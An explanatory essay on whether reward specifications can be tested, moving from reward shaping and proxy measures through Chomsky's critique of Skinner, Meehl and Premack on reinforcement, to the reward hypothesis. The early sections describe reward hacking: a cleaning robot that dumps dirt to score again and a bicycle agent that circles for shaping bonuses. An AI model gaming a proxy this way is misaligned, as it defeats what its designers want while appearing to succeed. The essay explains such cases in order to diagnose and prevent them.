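# Testability of reward specifications in reinforcement learning and AI training

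## What it means to test a reward term

A reward specification states what training an AI system should achieve, and it includes the procedure that turns this statement into a number. The number may come from a formula, a set of automatic tests, a written checklist, or a second model trained to score the first model's output. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives such numbers as scores, and shifts towards the actions that led to higher ones. Most specifications have several components, or reward terms, such as "no collision", "tests pass" or "the answer is helpful". Each of these reads like a plain description of something in the world. Could anyone find out that such a term is wrong, and does it keep its meaning when the system moves to a new setting? Physicists and psychologists asked similar questions about their own measurements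 long before reinforcement learning existed.

### A robot that earns points for dirt

In the example of a robot cleaning a flat, the *agent* is the part that makes the decisions. The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, including where the robot is, how much dirt is on the floor and how full the bin is. At each time step, the agent takes an action (such as moving, vacuuming or emptying the bin), the state changes, and the *reward function* gives a number for that step. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. This setup is called a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the current state and action determine the probabilities of what happens next, regardless of what happened earlier.

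Training aims at the total over time. If the rewards are R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on, the *discounted return* is

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. An optimal policy is one whose expected return is the highest possible from every state.

Suppose the designer gives one point per gram of dirt removed, the floor holds 10 grams, the robot can clear them in one step, and γ is 0.9. A robot that sucks up the dirt and then stands still has a return of 10. A robot that alternates between sucking up the dirt and tipping it back out receives 10, 0, 10, 0 and so on, for a return of 10/(1 − 0.81), or about 52.6. The reward function therefore ranks the absurd policy far above the sensible one.

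Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Artificial Intelligence*, warned of an agent that brings in a load of dirt each morning to clean it up, and the version with the dumped bin appears in a later edition's chapter, *Intelligent Agents*. The remedy there is to give a point for each clean square at each time step. If the whole floor counts as one square, the robot that cleans once and stops now has a return of 10 and the dumping robot about 5.3, so the reward ranks them correctly. A designer might choose the worse measure because, as Russell and Norvig observed, it is easier to weigh dirt than to determine how clean a floor is. "Dirt removed" is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants, and the dumping robot is a case of *reward hacking* because it raises the measured reward while doing worse at the job.

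### Adding hints without changing the task

An agent can be slow to learn from a reward for the finished result, since it may wander for a long time before it earns any. Designers therefore often add rewards for signs of progress, a practice called shaping, but this easily goes wrong. In a set of lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes how Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent in 1998 to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but didn't penalise it for driving away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

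The arithmetic behind the circles is simple. Let every move cost 1 point and let each move towards the goal earn a bonus of 3. A move forward then nets 2 and a move back nets −1, so each trip there and back yields a profit of 1, and the agent can repeat it for ever. The cure is to charge for the way back what the way forward earned. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave the general form. Assign to every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and for a move from s to the next state s′ add

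F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the original reward.

Adding F leaves the best policies unchanged because nearly all of its discounted sum cancels. Along any path, the γΦ(s′) gained on entering a state cancels the −Φ of that same state at the next step, which is discounted once more. Only −Φ of the starting state remains, plus a term for the far future that shrinks to zero when γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. The agent cannot influence where it starts, so every policy's return from a given state shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same. As Klassen notes, this holds for every policy, not only the best one, so a nearly optimal policy also remains nearly optimal. Without discounting (γ = 1), the argument also requires that every policy eventually reach a final state where rewards stop, and that this state have potential zero.

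For the robot, let Φ be minus the number of grams on the floor. The formula then gives a bonus of 10 for clearing the floor, −9 for tipping the dirt back out, and 1 per step for leaving the dirt there. Over an unlimited run, the discounted bonuses add up to 10 for each of the three policies below.

| Policy | Return for grams removed | Return for a clean floor | Clean floor plus shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
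| Clean once, then stand still | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Clean and tip out, for ever | 52.6 | 5.3 | 15.3 |
| Never clean | 0 | 0 | 10 |

A count of dirt is therefore harmless as a hint if it falls when dirt is put back, but ruinous if it can only rise. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: for any other form of F, there is some environment in which it changes the best policy, so no other form is safe without further knowledge of the environment. Course slides from Brown University (2024) state that, without discounting, the shaping rewards around any closed cycle of states must sum to zero. This rule can test a reward term without a training run, because finding a loop with a positive sum refutes the claim that a bonus is only guidance.

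The theorem also implies that two reward functions can differ at nearly every step and still define the same task. Comparing their values directly is therefore a poor test of whether they agree. Researchers have since built comparison measures that discount such differences.

### Code, match and behaviour

When a robot behaves badly after training, its designer has little idea where to look for the cause, because any of three things may have failed.

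The code may not compute the stated term. Suppose the definition is "grams removed in this step" but the program returns the total weight in the bin. A robot that picks up 10 grams then scores 10 points in that step and in every later step. A tester can catch this by spilling 10 grams, running the robot for three steps, and comparing the program's total (30) with the total the definition requires (10). This test doesn't depend on whether grams are worth rewarding. *Intelligent Agents* draws a similar distinction between the agent function, a mathematical description, and the agent program, which implements it on a physical machine.

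A reward term can also be coded correctly but not match what the designer wants. Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, calls a reward function perfectly aligned when it ranks outcomes, and gambles over outcomes, as the human stakeholder does. The designer can also test this before training by describing a few possible runs, having the stakeholder rank them, and checking whether their returns give the same ranking. The table above is such a test, and "grams removed" fails it. Knox also recommends rewards whose sum has a plain meaning. For example, a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches the goal sums to minus the time taken. A reward of +1 for each step towards the goal sums to the number of approaching steps, which an agent can increase by walking away and coming back.

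A reward term can match a stakeholder's rankings on a handful of runs and still be incomplete. *Intelligent Agents* points out that a robot that does a mediocre job all the time can reach the same average cleanliness as one that cleans energetically and then takes long breaks. If the householder cares which of the two she gets, "clean floor" is incomplete, but asking her to rank only clean and dirty flats would not reveal this.

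Finally, training on the term may fail to produce the behaviour that the term ranks highest, because the robot never tries the right actions or training stops too soon. A flawed reward can also produce good behaviour by luck. A robot on the per-gram reward may clean impeccably for months because it never happened to tip out its bin. Behaviour is therefore weak evidence of whether a reward is good, yet most designers rely on it. In a survey of 24 expert practitioners reported in Knox's slides, 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error, which means writing a candidate, training on it, looking at the resulting policy and adjusting. The slides also report that a reward function that gives the best performance in one learning context (one combination of algorithm, settings and tasks) can be suboptimal in another. A reward tuned by trial and error may therefore work well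 because of the learner it was tuned on.

### Four ideas about measurement

The philosopher of science Karl Popper held that a claim is scientific only if it is *falsifiable*, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. Falsifiability applies to the claims people attach to a reward term, such as that the program counts grams, that more grams mean a cleaner flat, or that a robot trained on grams will leave the flat clean. Observations could contradict each of these. The term itself, "one point per gram", is a stipulation, so it is neither true nor false. Some claims about reward are not falsifiable. If the only evidence of what a robot finds rewarding is what it does, no behaviour could contradict the claim that it always does what it finds most rewarding. Critics have made a similar complaint about B. F. Skinner's use of the word "reinforcement".

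One way to make a term definite is to give it an *operational definition*, which defines it by the procedure for measuring it. The idea goes back to Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist. His laboratory reached pressures so high that every existing gauge broke down, so he had to ask what "pressure" meant in that range. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), Bridgman wrote in 1927 that a concept is "nothing more than a set of operations", and he accepted that two sets of operations therefore define two concepts. If "dirt removed" means the increase in the weight of the bin, then a robot that estimates dirt from photographs of the floor has a different reward term, even if the documentation uses the same name for both.

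Carl Hempel objected that this view would multiply concepts of length and temperature without end and defeat the aim of a simple, unified science. *Operationism again* traces a blunter version of the objection to 1928, according to which two rulers would give two concepts of length, and so would one ruler used at two different times. Bridgman's partial answer was to let procedures share a name if they agreed over the range where both could be used, though he thought this agreement justified the name only on practical grounds and did not prove that they measured the same thing. A reward designer can apply this rule by weighing the bin and photographing the floor in the same fifty rooms, and keeping the common name only if the figures agree. That agreement would not show that the two measures also agree in a room whose floor is unlike the others.

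A further difficulty, which matters more for rewards, is that the scale cannot be wrong about "dirt removed" if the term means only the weight of the bin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following Donald Gillies, says that a method that defines its concept is valid by convention, and that asking whether a method is valid makes sense only when the concept has some meaning beyond the method. The robot's designer plainly had such a meaning in mind, because otherwise the dumping trick would not count as a failure.

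Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) sets out a way to check measures of qualities that no single procedure defines. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a measure captures the quality it is named after, and the question arises whenever no single criterion is accepted as fully adequate. Their example is a test meant to measure proneness to anxiety. Its scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That alone proves little, since the test could just as well measure academic ambition. So they add further findings, which are invented: a correlation of 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and almost none with social class or vocational aims. The near-zero correlations matter as much as the high ones because they make the academic ambition explanation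 implausible.

If the weight of the robot's bin measures dirt, it should rise and fall with the residents' judgement of how dirty the floor is and with the dust on a white cloth, and it should have little to do with how many fibres the carpet sheds. If it follows the fibres, "dirt" is the wrong name for it. When two measures disagree, the disagreement alone does not show which is at fault. Cronbach and Meehl write that when two tests correlate poorly, the fault may lie in either test or in the concept of the quality itself. The original measure may even be the one to discard. People first judged heat by touch, and they came to trust the thermometer because it roughly agreed with touch. It then proved so much more regular that nobody now corrects a thermometer by feel.

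Kearns (2025) applies the same reasoning to language models in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, arguing that a score on a set of mathematics problems matters only as evidence that the model can do mathematics, and that researchers often report the score as if it were the ability. This problem is much greater for rewards than for questionnaires, because training searches for behaviour that raises the score and so tends to find cases where the score is high but the quality is low. For example, the weight of the bin may follow cleanliness almost perfectly across fifty rooms cleaned by an ordinary robot, but we could not infer from this how well the weight measures cleanliness when a robot has learned to tip out its bin.

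*Measurement invariance* means that equal amounts of the measured quality get equal scores in different settings or groups. Cronbach and Meehl touch on it when they list how culture-free a test is among the questions that construct validity covers. Suppose a camera scores how clean the robot's floor is. Ten grams of dust show up clearly on white kitchen tiles but not on a grey living room carpet. The camera may rank floors correctly within each room, but its scores can't be compared between rooms. A robot rewarded by this camera gains little from cleaning the carpet. The "policy invariance" of the shaping theorem is a different property, which means that the best policy stays the same when the reward changes in one particular way.

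### Three questions for every case

The same three questions apply to Skinner's "reinforcement", driving rewards, checklists for chatbots and the other cases that follow, although they differ in almost every technical respect.

1. **What observation would show the term to be wrong?** For "grams removed", one is a run in which the count goes up while the floor gets no cleaner. If nobody can describe such an observation for a term, nobody can test it.

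2. **Can the term be measured without first looking at the result it is meant to explain or secure?** A scale in the bin gives a reading whether or not the flat ends up clean, so the designer can discover that the two have come apart. If she decides what counts as dirt only after hearing whether the residents are satisfied, she cannot.

3. **Does it give the same verdict on the same thing in a second setting?** Ten grams of dust should score alike on tile and on carpet, and with last year's camera and this year's.

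## "Reinforcement" in Skinner's account of language

The American psychologist B. F. Skinner developed a small set of terms to describe how rats and pigeons learn, and in *Verbal Behavior* (1957) he applied them to human speech. In *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior* (1959), the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that these terms, though well defined in the laboratory, meant almost nothing when applied to conversation. The dispute centred on "reinforcement", and psychologists had already argued for years over whether that term explained anything even about rats.

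### A rat, a bar and a pellet

Skinner's standard apparatus was a box with a bar on one wall. When a rat pressed the bar, a food pellet dropped into a tray and a recorder logged the press. The rat would eventually press the bar, and then press it more often. Skinner called the pressing an *operant*, meaning behaviour that an animal produces without any obvious trigger, unlike a reflex. The pellet is a *reinforcer*. He measured the strength of the operant by how fast the rat kept pressing after the pellets stopped.

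The experimenter can then change one thing at a time. If pellets drop only when a light flashes, the rat comes to press the bar only when the light flashes. If only long presses release pellets, the presses get longer, and by tightening the requirement in small steps the experimenter can train fairly complex behaviour quickly. A stimulus that repeatedly accompanies food becomes a *secondary reinforcer*, and Skinner included money and approval in this class. He also made hunger measurable by defining drive as hours without food.

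In Skinner's laboratory experiments, observers who disagree about psychology can still agree on whether a rat pressed the lever and whether a food pellet fell. They can also stop the pellets and see whether the rat's pressing changes. Chomsky did not dispute this, and he called the laboratory insights "quite genuine".

Skinner described speech in the same terms. A remark is a response, the things and situations that make it likely are the stimuli that control it, and its effects, such as a listener's reaction, may reinforce it. When a child babbles, people react to the sounds that resemble words, and those sounds become more frequent. Skinner held that reinforcement is necessary both for learning a language and for keeping words available in the adult. He reported no new experiments on speech to support this, and relied on the results with animals and on many everyday examples.

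### From the box to conversation

Chomsky begins by arguing that anyone who uses the words "stimulus" and "response" must choose between a broad and a narrow definition. If a stimulus is any physical event that reaches an animal, and a response is anything the animal does, then nobody has shown that behaviour is lawful, because attention, mood and whim seem to govern so much of it. If the words apply only to events that are regularly related, as in Skinner's *The Behavior of Organisms* (1938), then behaviour is lawful by definition, but most of what an animal does no longer counts as behaviour.

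A psychologist could defend either choice. Chomsky objected that Skinner used the laboratory results, which depend on the narrow definitions, as proof that his system was scientific, and loose everyday analogies as proof that it covered a great deal. The words in the two settings might then be "mere homonyms", only vaguely alike in meaning. Chomsky set out to show that the book covers almost nothing about language if its terms keep their technical sense, and is no more scientific than older accounts if they don't.

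Skinner's best-known example is a person who looks at a painting and says "Dutch". For Skinner, subtle properties of the painting control this response. But the same person might have said that the painting clashed with the wallpaper, hung too low, or brought back last summer's camping trip, and Skinner would have to say that some other property controlled each of those remarks. A suitable property is always available, because a painting has as many properties as we have descriptions for it. The light in the rat's box flashes whether or not the rat presses, but nobody can name the stimulus in the painting until the person speaks, so it can't be used to predict the response.

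Proper names raise a similar difficulty. Skinner said that a specific person or thing controls the use of its name, and elsewhere that a stimulus controls a response by making it more probable when the stimulus is present. Chomsky remarked that he had often used the words "Eisenhower" and "Moscow" without being stimulated by the man or the city. People also don't become more likely to say someone's full name when that person is standing in front of them.

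"Strength" also changes its meaning. In the box it is the rate of pressing, but in speech Skinner also counted loudness, pitch, speed and repetition. He gave the example of a visitor who sees a prized work of art and exclaims "Beautiful!" Chomsky pointed out that a visitor who looks in silence for a while and then murmurs the word may impress the owner just as much, although the response is very weak by these measures. Cronbach and Meehl would have investigated this disagreement between measures. Skinner thought the disagreement unimportant because everyone in the culture understands these signs. That may be true, but then the strength of a remark is judged by the listener's ordinary understanding of it, rather than measured by a recorder as it was in the box.

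### A law that could not fail

In 1938 Skinner defined a reinforcing stimulus by its power to increase the strength of a response. His basic law, a version of the *law of effect*, is that a response grows stronger when a reinforcing stimulus follows it. Under his definition, this means that a response grows stronger when something that strengthens it follows it. Chomsky called the law a tautology because no observation could contradict it.

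Chomsky wrote that Skinner's definition of reinforcement is perfectly appropriate for studying schedules of reinforcement, for instance whether a rat works harder when it gets a pellet after every press or only after some presses. In such experiments, the experimenter already knows that pellets work as reinforcers. The definition fails in everyday life, where nobody has listed what reinforces whom, and under what conditions.

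The claim that reinforcement is *necessary* for learning looks more testable, because someone might find learning without it. In a classic experiment by Blodgett, rats first explored a maze with no reward. When food was introduced, their errors dropped markedly compared with those of rats that had not explored, so they had apparently learned the layout without a reward. Other experimenters found that monkeys will keep solving problems when the only reward is thirty seconds of looking out of a window. These results troubled psychologists who held that a reinforcer must reduce some bodily drive, and some of them responded by proposing a drive to explore. Chomsky objected that the only evidence for such drives was the learning they were supposed to explain.

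Skinner had rejected the drive theory, and in Chomsky's view this left him worse off, because no result of this sort could count against his account. Some circumstance accompanies everything we do, and if we use the word loosely enough, we can call that circumstance the reinforcement. If a child sees an adult use a comb and then tries to comb its own hair without instruction, we can say that behaving like the adult is reinforcing.

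Chomsky collected examples from the book to show how loosely Skinner used the term. A child who imitates the sound of an aeroplane reinforces itself automatically. A man talks to himself because of the reinforcement he receives. The effect of a work on other people reinforces the artist, and readers who live centuries later may reinforce a writer. People may find it reinforcing to describe circumstances that would be reinforcing if they occurred, or to hear their own name when nobody has spoken it. In several of these cases the reinforcer never reaches the person, and in some it doesn't exist, so the person only has to imagine it or hope for it.

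Chomsky concluded that "reinforces" had become a cover term for "wants", "likes" and "wishes that it were so". The term adds nothing to these expressions and hides the differences between them. A person can want to finish a book without liking the work, and can wish for rain without doing anything about it. The same suspicion applies to "reward" in the reward hypothesis, the claim that every goal amounts to maximising a reward.

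### Postman's charge

Chomsky acknowledged that the complaint about tautology was older than his review. Edward Thorndike, who named the law of effect, had said that satisfaction strengthens the response it follows. To avoid relying on private feelings, he defined a satisfying state of affairs as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to attain or preserve. Postman (1947), in *The History and Present Status of the Law of Effect*, observed that a critic could reduce this to "The animal does what it does because it does it".

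Postman admitted that this was probably not quite fair, and his own objection was more specific. Thorndike and his colleagues had made no serious attempt to find out, independently of the learning that followed, whether their rewards satisfied anyone. In many of their experiments the reward was the word "Right" and the punishment was the word "Wrong", sometimes with a little money gained or lost. They assumed that "Right" pleased people and "Wrong" annoyed them. But both words also carry information. A person who hears "Wrong" may pick a different answer next time without being annoyed, and we can't tell from a record of the answers which account is correct.

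Thorndike later spoke of an "O.K. reaction", an unknown process in the nerve cells that a satisfier sets off and that strengthens a connection. Postman replied that this reaction had no measurable properties and that researchers could infer it only after learning had taken place. He thought the law of effect could still be useful for research if someone defined satisfaction independently of learning.

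### Meehl's Martian

Paul Meehl, in *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect*, answered Postman in 1950, nine years before Chomsky's review. He first asked what "circular" means. A definition is circular if it uses the term it defines. "A reinforcer is a stimulus that increases the strength of the response before it" isn't circular, because we can tell that a rat turns right more often without knowing anything about reinforcers. A proof is circular if it assumes its own conclusion, but Meehl knew of no responsible theorist who had tried to prove the law of effect that way. Experimenters on both sides were testing the law, which they would have had little reason to do if it followed from a definition.

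Still, Meehl granted that the definition makes people uneasy. If whatever strengthens a response is a reinforcer, then every case of learning seems to guarantee that there was one. The obvious remedy is to define reinforcers by something other than learning, and Meehl considered several alternatives. Pleasure can't be used to identify reinforcers for rats, or for humans whose motives are unconscious. Nobody has found a physical property that all rewarding objects share, and we would need to know which objects were rewarding before we could look for one. The bodily events behind drives were too poorly understood to base a definition on. He therefore kept the definition by effect and tried to show how it could support a law with real content.

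He imagined a scientist from Mars who has never felt a need or a satisfaction, and who watches a rat run through a T-shaped maze. At first the rat turns left and right about equally often, but after many runs it turns right nearly every time. The Martian wonders whether something that follows the right turn is responsible. He notes that a right turn brings the rat nearer to a green wall, twists its body to the right, ends in a box with knots in the wood, and takes the rat closer to the North Pole and to a dynamo across the campus. It also leads to a cup of sunflower seeds. He varies these one by one and finds that without the seeds no preference develops, but changing any of the others makes no difference.

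On some days even the seeds have little effect. The Martian sees that the rat hardly eats on those days, and he traces this to how recently it was fed. He can then state the law that, for a rat that has gone without food, a turn in this maze becomes more frequent if seeds follow it. Meehl calls a stimulus that figures in such a law a *situational reinforcer*. The definition doesn't imply that any exist. The Martian learned from observation that seeds are one, and he could have found that they weren't.

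The Martian then tries the seeds on other behaviour and finds that they also strengthen chain-pulling, lever-pressing and marble-rolling in rats. He infers that sunflower seeds are a *trans-situational reinforcer*, one that strengthens every response the animal can learn. After finding the same with other reinforcers, he concludes that all reinforcers are trans-situational, which Meehl calls the *Weak Law of Effect*.

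A stimulus that strengthens right turns but never chain-pulling would refute the Weak Law, provided other experiments have shown that rats can learn to pull chains. Meehl didn't think a few exceptions would be a disaster, since researchers could describe them and look for a pattern.

The Martian may also be tempted by a bolder claim, the *Strong Law of Effect*, that every learned increase in the strength of a response requires a trans-situational reinforcer. One could refute it by finding an animal that learned without such a reinforcer, or by removing the reinforcer and getting the same learning. Meehl admitted that this is difficult in practice. In Blodgett's experiment, the big drop in errors came after the rats found food, so a defender of the law can say that the food completed the learning. As long as the law includes no amounts or times, it is difficult to design an experiment that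 would prove him wrong.

Meehl's answer also depends on the word "learnable", which could easily be used to excuse every failure. He listed the limits he had in mind. An animal can't learn to respond to a difference it can't perceive, some sequences are too complex for a species, and a response may have to compete with a much stronger one. Meehl doubted that anyone could train a starving cat to carry fresh liver to a box across the room, drop it in and come back for its food, because the cat would eat the liver.

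If an experimenter could call a response unlearnable whenever food failed to strengthen it, no evidence could refute the Weak Law. Meehl prevented this by defining a learnable response as one whose strength can rise through experience of any sort, with no mention of reinforcers. For the cat, the experimenter must also name the response that interferes. We could test whether eating interferes by giving the cat a wooden block to carry instead of the liver. If the cat still didn't learn, eating would not explain the failure.

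Physicists can define force in a similar way, as whatever accelerates a mass, and then nobody can discover an acceleration without a force. They still had to discover that an electric current exerts a force on a compass needle, because the definition does not imply it. Likewise, Meehl thought, we define a reinforcer by its effect and then have to find out which things have that effect.

### Rats that drink in order to run

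David Premack soon challenged the idea that a reinforcer works on every learnable response. Premack (1959), in *Toward Empirical Behavior Laws*, proposed measuring how often an animal does each of two things when both are freely available and neither depends on the other. His rule was that the opportunity to do one thing will reinforce another if, and only if, the animal does the first more often under these conditions. A hungry rat eats at a higher rate than it presses bars, so eating reinforces pressing. On this view, food is not special, and whether something is a reinforcer depends on which response it is supposed to reinforce.

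Premack illustrated the method with one capuchin monkey, a lever and a small hinged door. He first recorded how often the monkey used each device alone, then gave it both together, and then locked one so that the monkey had to operate the other to unlock it.

| Condition | Lever presses (average) | Door openings (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Each available alone | about 50 | about 100 |
| Both free | about 36 | about 90 |
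| Opening the door unlocks the lever | about 22 | about 80 |
| Pressing the lever unlocks the door | about 120 | reduced at first, back to about 100 by the end |

The monkey more than doubled its lever pressing when pressing gave access to the door, but it didn't open the door more often to get at the lever. After Premack removed the door, the monkey pressed at a raised rate for two sessions and then fell below its original level. He offered these numbers as an example of a method. He conceded that in the third condition the monkey often let some time pass between opening the door and pressing the lever, so the lever may have failed to reinforce door opening because pressing didn't follow closely enough.

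By the same rule, it should be possible to reinforce eating in an animal that prefers another activity. Premack tested a class of 33 first-graders with a pinball machine and a chocolate dispenser. In the first session he measured whether each child preferred playing or eating, and in the second he tested the rule. He reported that eating could be reinforced in children who played at a higher rate than they ate.

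The clearest demonstration used rats with access to water and a running wheel. According to Eisenberger et al. (1967), Premack arranged conditions in 1962 so that the same rats sometimes ran more than they drank and sometimes drank more than they ran. In both cases the more probable activity reinforced the less probable one. *The economics of reinforcement*, a university handout on Premack's work, states that rats with plenty of water will drink more to get a chance to run, while thirsty rats will run more to get a drink.

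This reversal doesn't refute the Weak Law by itself, because Meehl always paired a reinforcer with a feeding or drinking schedule. He could therefore treat water for a thirsty rat and water for a rat that has drunk its fill as two different cases. The problem arises when we keep the schedule fixed and add a third activity. Suppose a rat with plenty of water runs more than it drinks, and drinks more than it presses a bar. By Premack's rule, the chance to drink will strengthen its bar pressing but not its running. Yet running is learnable, since thirsty rats run more in order to drink. The same reinforcer therefore works on one learnable response and fails on another, which contradicts the Weak Law.

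If Premack was right, the Weak Law is false as Meehl worded it, but the idea of reinforcement becomes more testable. Premack's method provides what Postman had asked for, a measure that doesn't depend on the learning it is meant to explain. The experimenter counts lever presses and door openings on days when nothing depends on either, then makes a prediction about which will reinforce the other that could turn out to be wrong.

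Premack's rule needed correction. Timberlake and Allison (1974), in *Response Deprivation*, argued that an activity acts as a reinforcer when the arrangement keeps an animal from doing it as much as it would if left alone. Under a strict enough restriction, even the less frequent activity can reinforce the more frequent one. Experimenters could find the error only because Premack had said in advance what should happen.

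Chomsky added in a note that a stimulus reinforces only in a particular situation, and that the same object may reinforce, punish or go unnoticed depending on the arrangement. Premack published the same view that year. Skinner could leave this out as long as he kept to one simple experiment, but a theory of speech has to account for it because speakers and their circumstances differ so much.

### What generality can and cannot do

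Someone could accept all these experiments and still doubt that generality across responses has anything to do with circularity. Suppose that sunflower seeds strengthened right turns in a T-maze and nothing else. "Seeds strengthen right turns" would be a very narrow law, but it could still be false, so it would not be circular. And a law that was true by definition would remain true by definition no matter how many responses we tested.

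This objection seems correct, and Meehl's own reasoning supports it. He had dismissed both kinds of circularity before he introduced the Martian, and he said that each situational law has factual content. Generality justifies explaining a new case by an old finding. If seeds have already reinforced lever pressing and chain pulling, and a rat then learns to roll marbles for them, we can cite the seeds as the cause without waiting to see whether the rolling increases. There may be other good grounds for this kind of explanation. Premack's free rates, for example, allow a prediction about a reinforcer that works on only some responses.

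Unlike Meehl, Paniagua (1985) argued in *The Relational Definition of Reinforcement* that Skinner's definition is circular because it defines one thing by its relation to another, and that all such definitions are tautological. He didn't consider this a problem, since physics, genetics, economics and evolutionary theory contain definitions of the same sort. He and Meehl disagree largely about the word "circular". On either view, the definition of a reinforcer can't be false, and it doesn't determine whether a pellet, a click or a kind word will act as one.

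### What survives of Chomsky's criticism

Chomsky wrote in a 1967 preface that, as far as he knew, nobody had tried to answer his review. The best-known answer is *On Chomsky's Review of Skinner's Verbal Behavior* (1970), by the psychologist Kenneth MacCorquodale, who had earlier worked with Meehl. MacCorquodale read Skinner's book as a hypothesis that speech obeys the laws experimenters had already found in other behaviour and needs no special principles. He granted that nobody had tested this directly, but he denied that Skinner's terms were paraphrases of everyday words, arguing that they refer to conditions an experimenter could in principle vary. He also objected that much of the review attacks the theory that reinforcement reduces a drive, which Skinner didn't hold.

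The last point is fair, though Chomsky had mentioned Skinner's rejection of the theory and later said he had meant to criticise behaviourist speculation in general. MacCorquodale's reading of the book as a hypothesis is the most favourable one available, and Chomsky's own notes contain some evidence for that hypothesis. In several dozen experiments, mostly with positive results, an experimenter said "right" or "good" whenever a person produced a certain kind of speech, such as a plural noun. Speakers then used more plural nouns, usually without noticing. The same method worked for expressing certain attitudes and for telling stories with a particular content. Here "response" and "reinforcement" mean what they meant in Skinner's box experiments, because an observer can count the nouns, hear the "good", and test what happens without it. The charge that the terms are mere homonyms is therefore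 too strong for this small part of human talk, though Chomsky doubted that such results reveal much about normal speech.

An experimenter could try something similar with "Dutch" by showing a person a long series of paintings, asking each time where the painter came from, and varying the light, subject and brushwork until it is clear which features prompt the word. The experimenter could then use those features to predict the answer for the next painting. But this works because the person is answering a set question, so remarks about wallpaper and camping trips are excluded. Ordinary conversation has no such restriction, and Skinner gave no method for finding the controlling stimulus there.

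Meehl's paper answers the charge that the law of effect is empty in principle, and Chomsky's remark about tautology applies only to the bare definition. But Meehl's defence requires anyone who says that something reinforced a response to point to an identifiable event that followed it, and to have independent grounds for believing that events of this kind strengthen behaviour. Skinner's claim about language is also much closer to the Strong Law than to the Weak one, since he held that reinforcement is necessary for all verbal behaviour. Meehl called the Strong Law a rash leap and did not try to show that it was true.

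Some of Skinner's examples could meet Meehl's condition if someone tested them. If a musician plays because hearing the music reinforces him, then the same music should also strengthen an unrelated response, such as pressing a key that turns on a recording. If the sound of an aeroplane reinforces a child's imitation of it, the child should also pull a cord to hear it. Either prediction could turn out to be false. Skinner reported no such tests, and without them, calling the sounds reinforcing adds nothing to the observation that the musician plays and the child imitates the aeroplane.

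The writer whose readers live centuries later can't meet the condition, because nothing the readers do can follow the writing within the writer's lifetime. A defender who said that the thought of future readers is the real reinforcer would have to find out when the thought occurs, by some means other than noticing that the writer keeps writing, and show that it also strengthens something else. Meehl's answer doesn't refute this part of Chomsky's criticism, and Meehl's own rules imply that Skinner had not explained a behaviour if he named a reinforcer only because the behaviour had occurred.

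## The claim that every goal is a reward

In 2004 Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, proposed the *reward hypothesis*, that any goal or purpose can be treated as maximizing the expected total of a single number the agent receives at each step. If he is right, a householder who wants a clean flat, quiet evenings and an unbroken vase can ask a robot for all of this by choosing the right reward function. But Chomsky had complained that "reinforces", in Skinner's equally general claim about speech, was only another way of saying "wants", and "reward" may have the same fault. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) tried to resolve the matter by working out exactly which goals a reward can represent.

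### Intelligence from a single reward

*Reward is enough* (2021), by Silver, Singh and colleagues including Sutton, proposes that we can understand intelligence and all its abilities as serving the maximisation of reward. This is separate from the reward hypothesis, because it concerns the abilities an agent develops while pursuing a reward, not whether some reward can express any given goal. For example, a squirrel that keeps its hunger low has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them, and bluff so that other squirrels don't steal them. On this view, perception, memory and social skill don't need separate objectives.

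The cognitive scientist Herbert Roitblat replied in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* that the argument is circular. He reduced it to three propositions: maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence, intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and success is measured by the reward obtained. Intelligence is then both defined as the ability to maximise reward and explained by reward maximisation. Roitblat compared this to the candidate in Molière's play who explains that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. He saw the same fault in Skinner's treatment of the remark "Dutch", in which some reward must explain the remark although nobody can say which.

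Roitblat also objected, separately from the circularity argument, that reward only selects among actions, so something else has to supply them. A mouse thrown into a cave, for example, will not learn to fly and use sonar like a bat. Silver's group relied heavily on the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned Go, chess and shogi from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Roitblat pointed out that its designers had also given it the rules, a representation of the board and a method for searching through possible moves.

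Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, argued that the thesis is a narrower version of behaviourism, with states as stimuli, actions as responses, and rewards as reinforcement. Silver and colleagues had said that reinforcement learning differs from behaviourism because its agents can build and use internal states. Glukhov replied that even radical behaviourists allowed for such states but thought them irrelevant or secondary to the history of reinforcement.

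Glukhov also discussed a hard case for the thesis: a typical innovator can expect to gain very little from innovating, and may even lose by it. A defender of the thesis can add "calling" and "personal fulfilment" to the innovator's reward until the total is positive, but Glukhov argued that it then seems impossible to identify what the innovator is maximising. Chomsky had made nearly the same point about the claim that future readers reinforce a writer.

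In their original article, Silver and colleagues answered the charge that their hypothesis is empty. They granted that any behaviour can be encoded by choosing a reward that induces it, for example by rewarding an agent for every grammatical sentence. They called their own hypothesis "much stronger" because it concerns abilities that nobody rewards directly. Suppose an agent gets +1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect a great many, it may have to recognise pebbles, understand tides, persuade people to help, and eventually found a company. None of this is in the definition of the reward. An experimenter can count pebbles without knowing whether the agent has learned to persuade anyone, so an agent could collect many pebbles without having learned to persuade.

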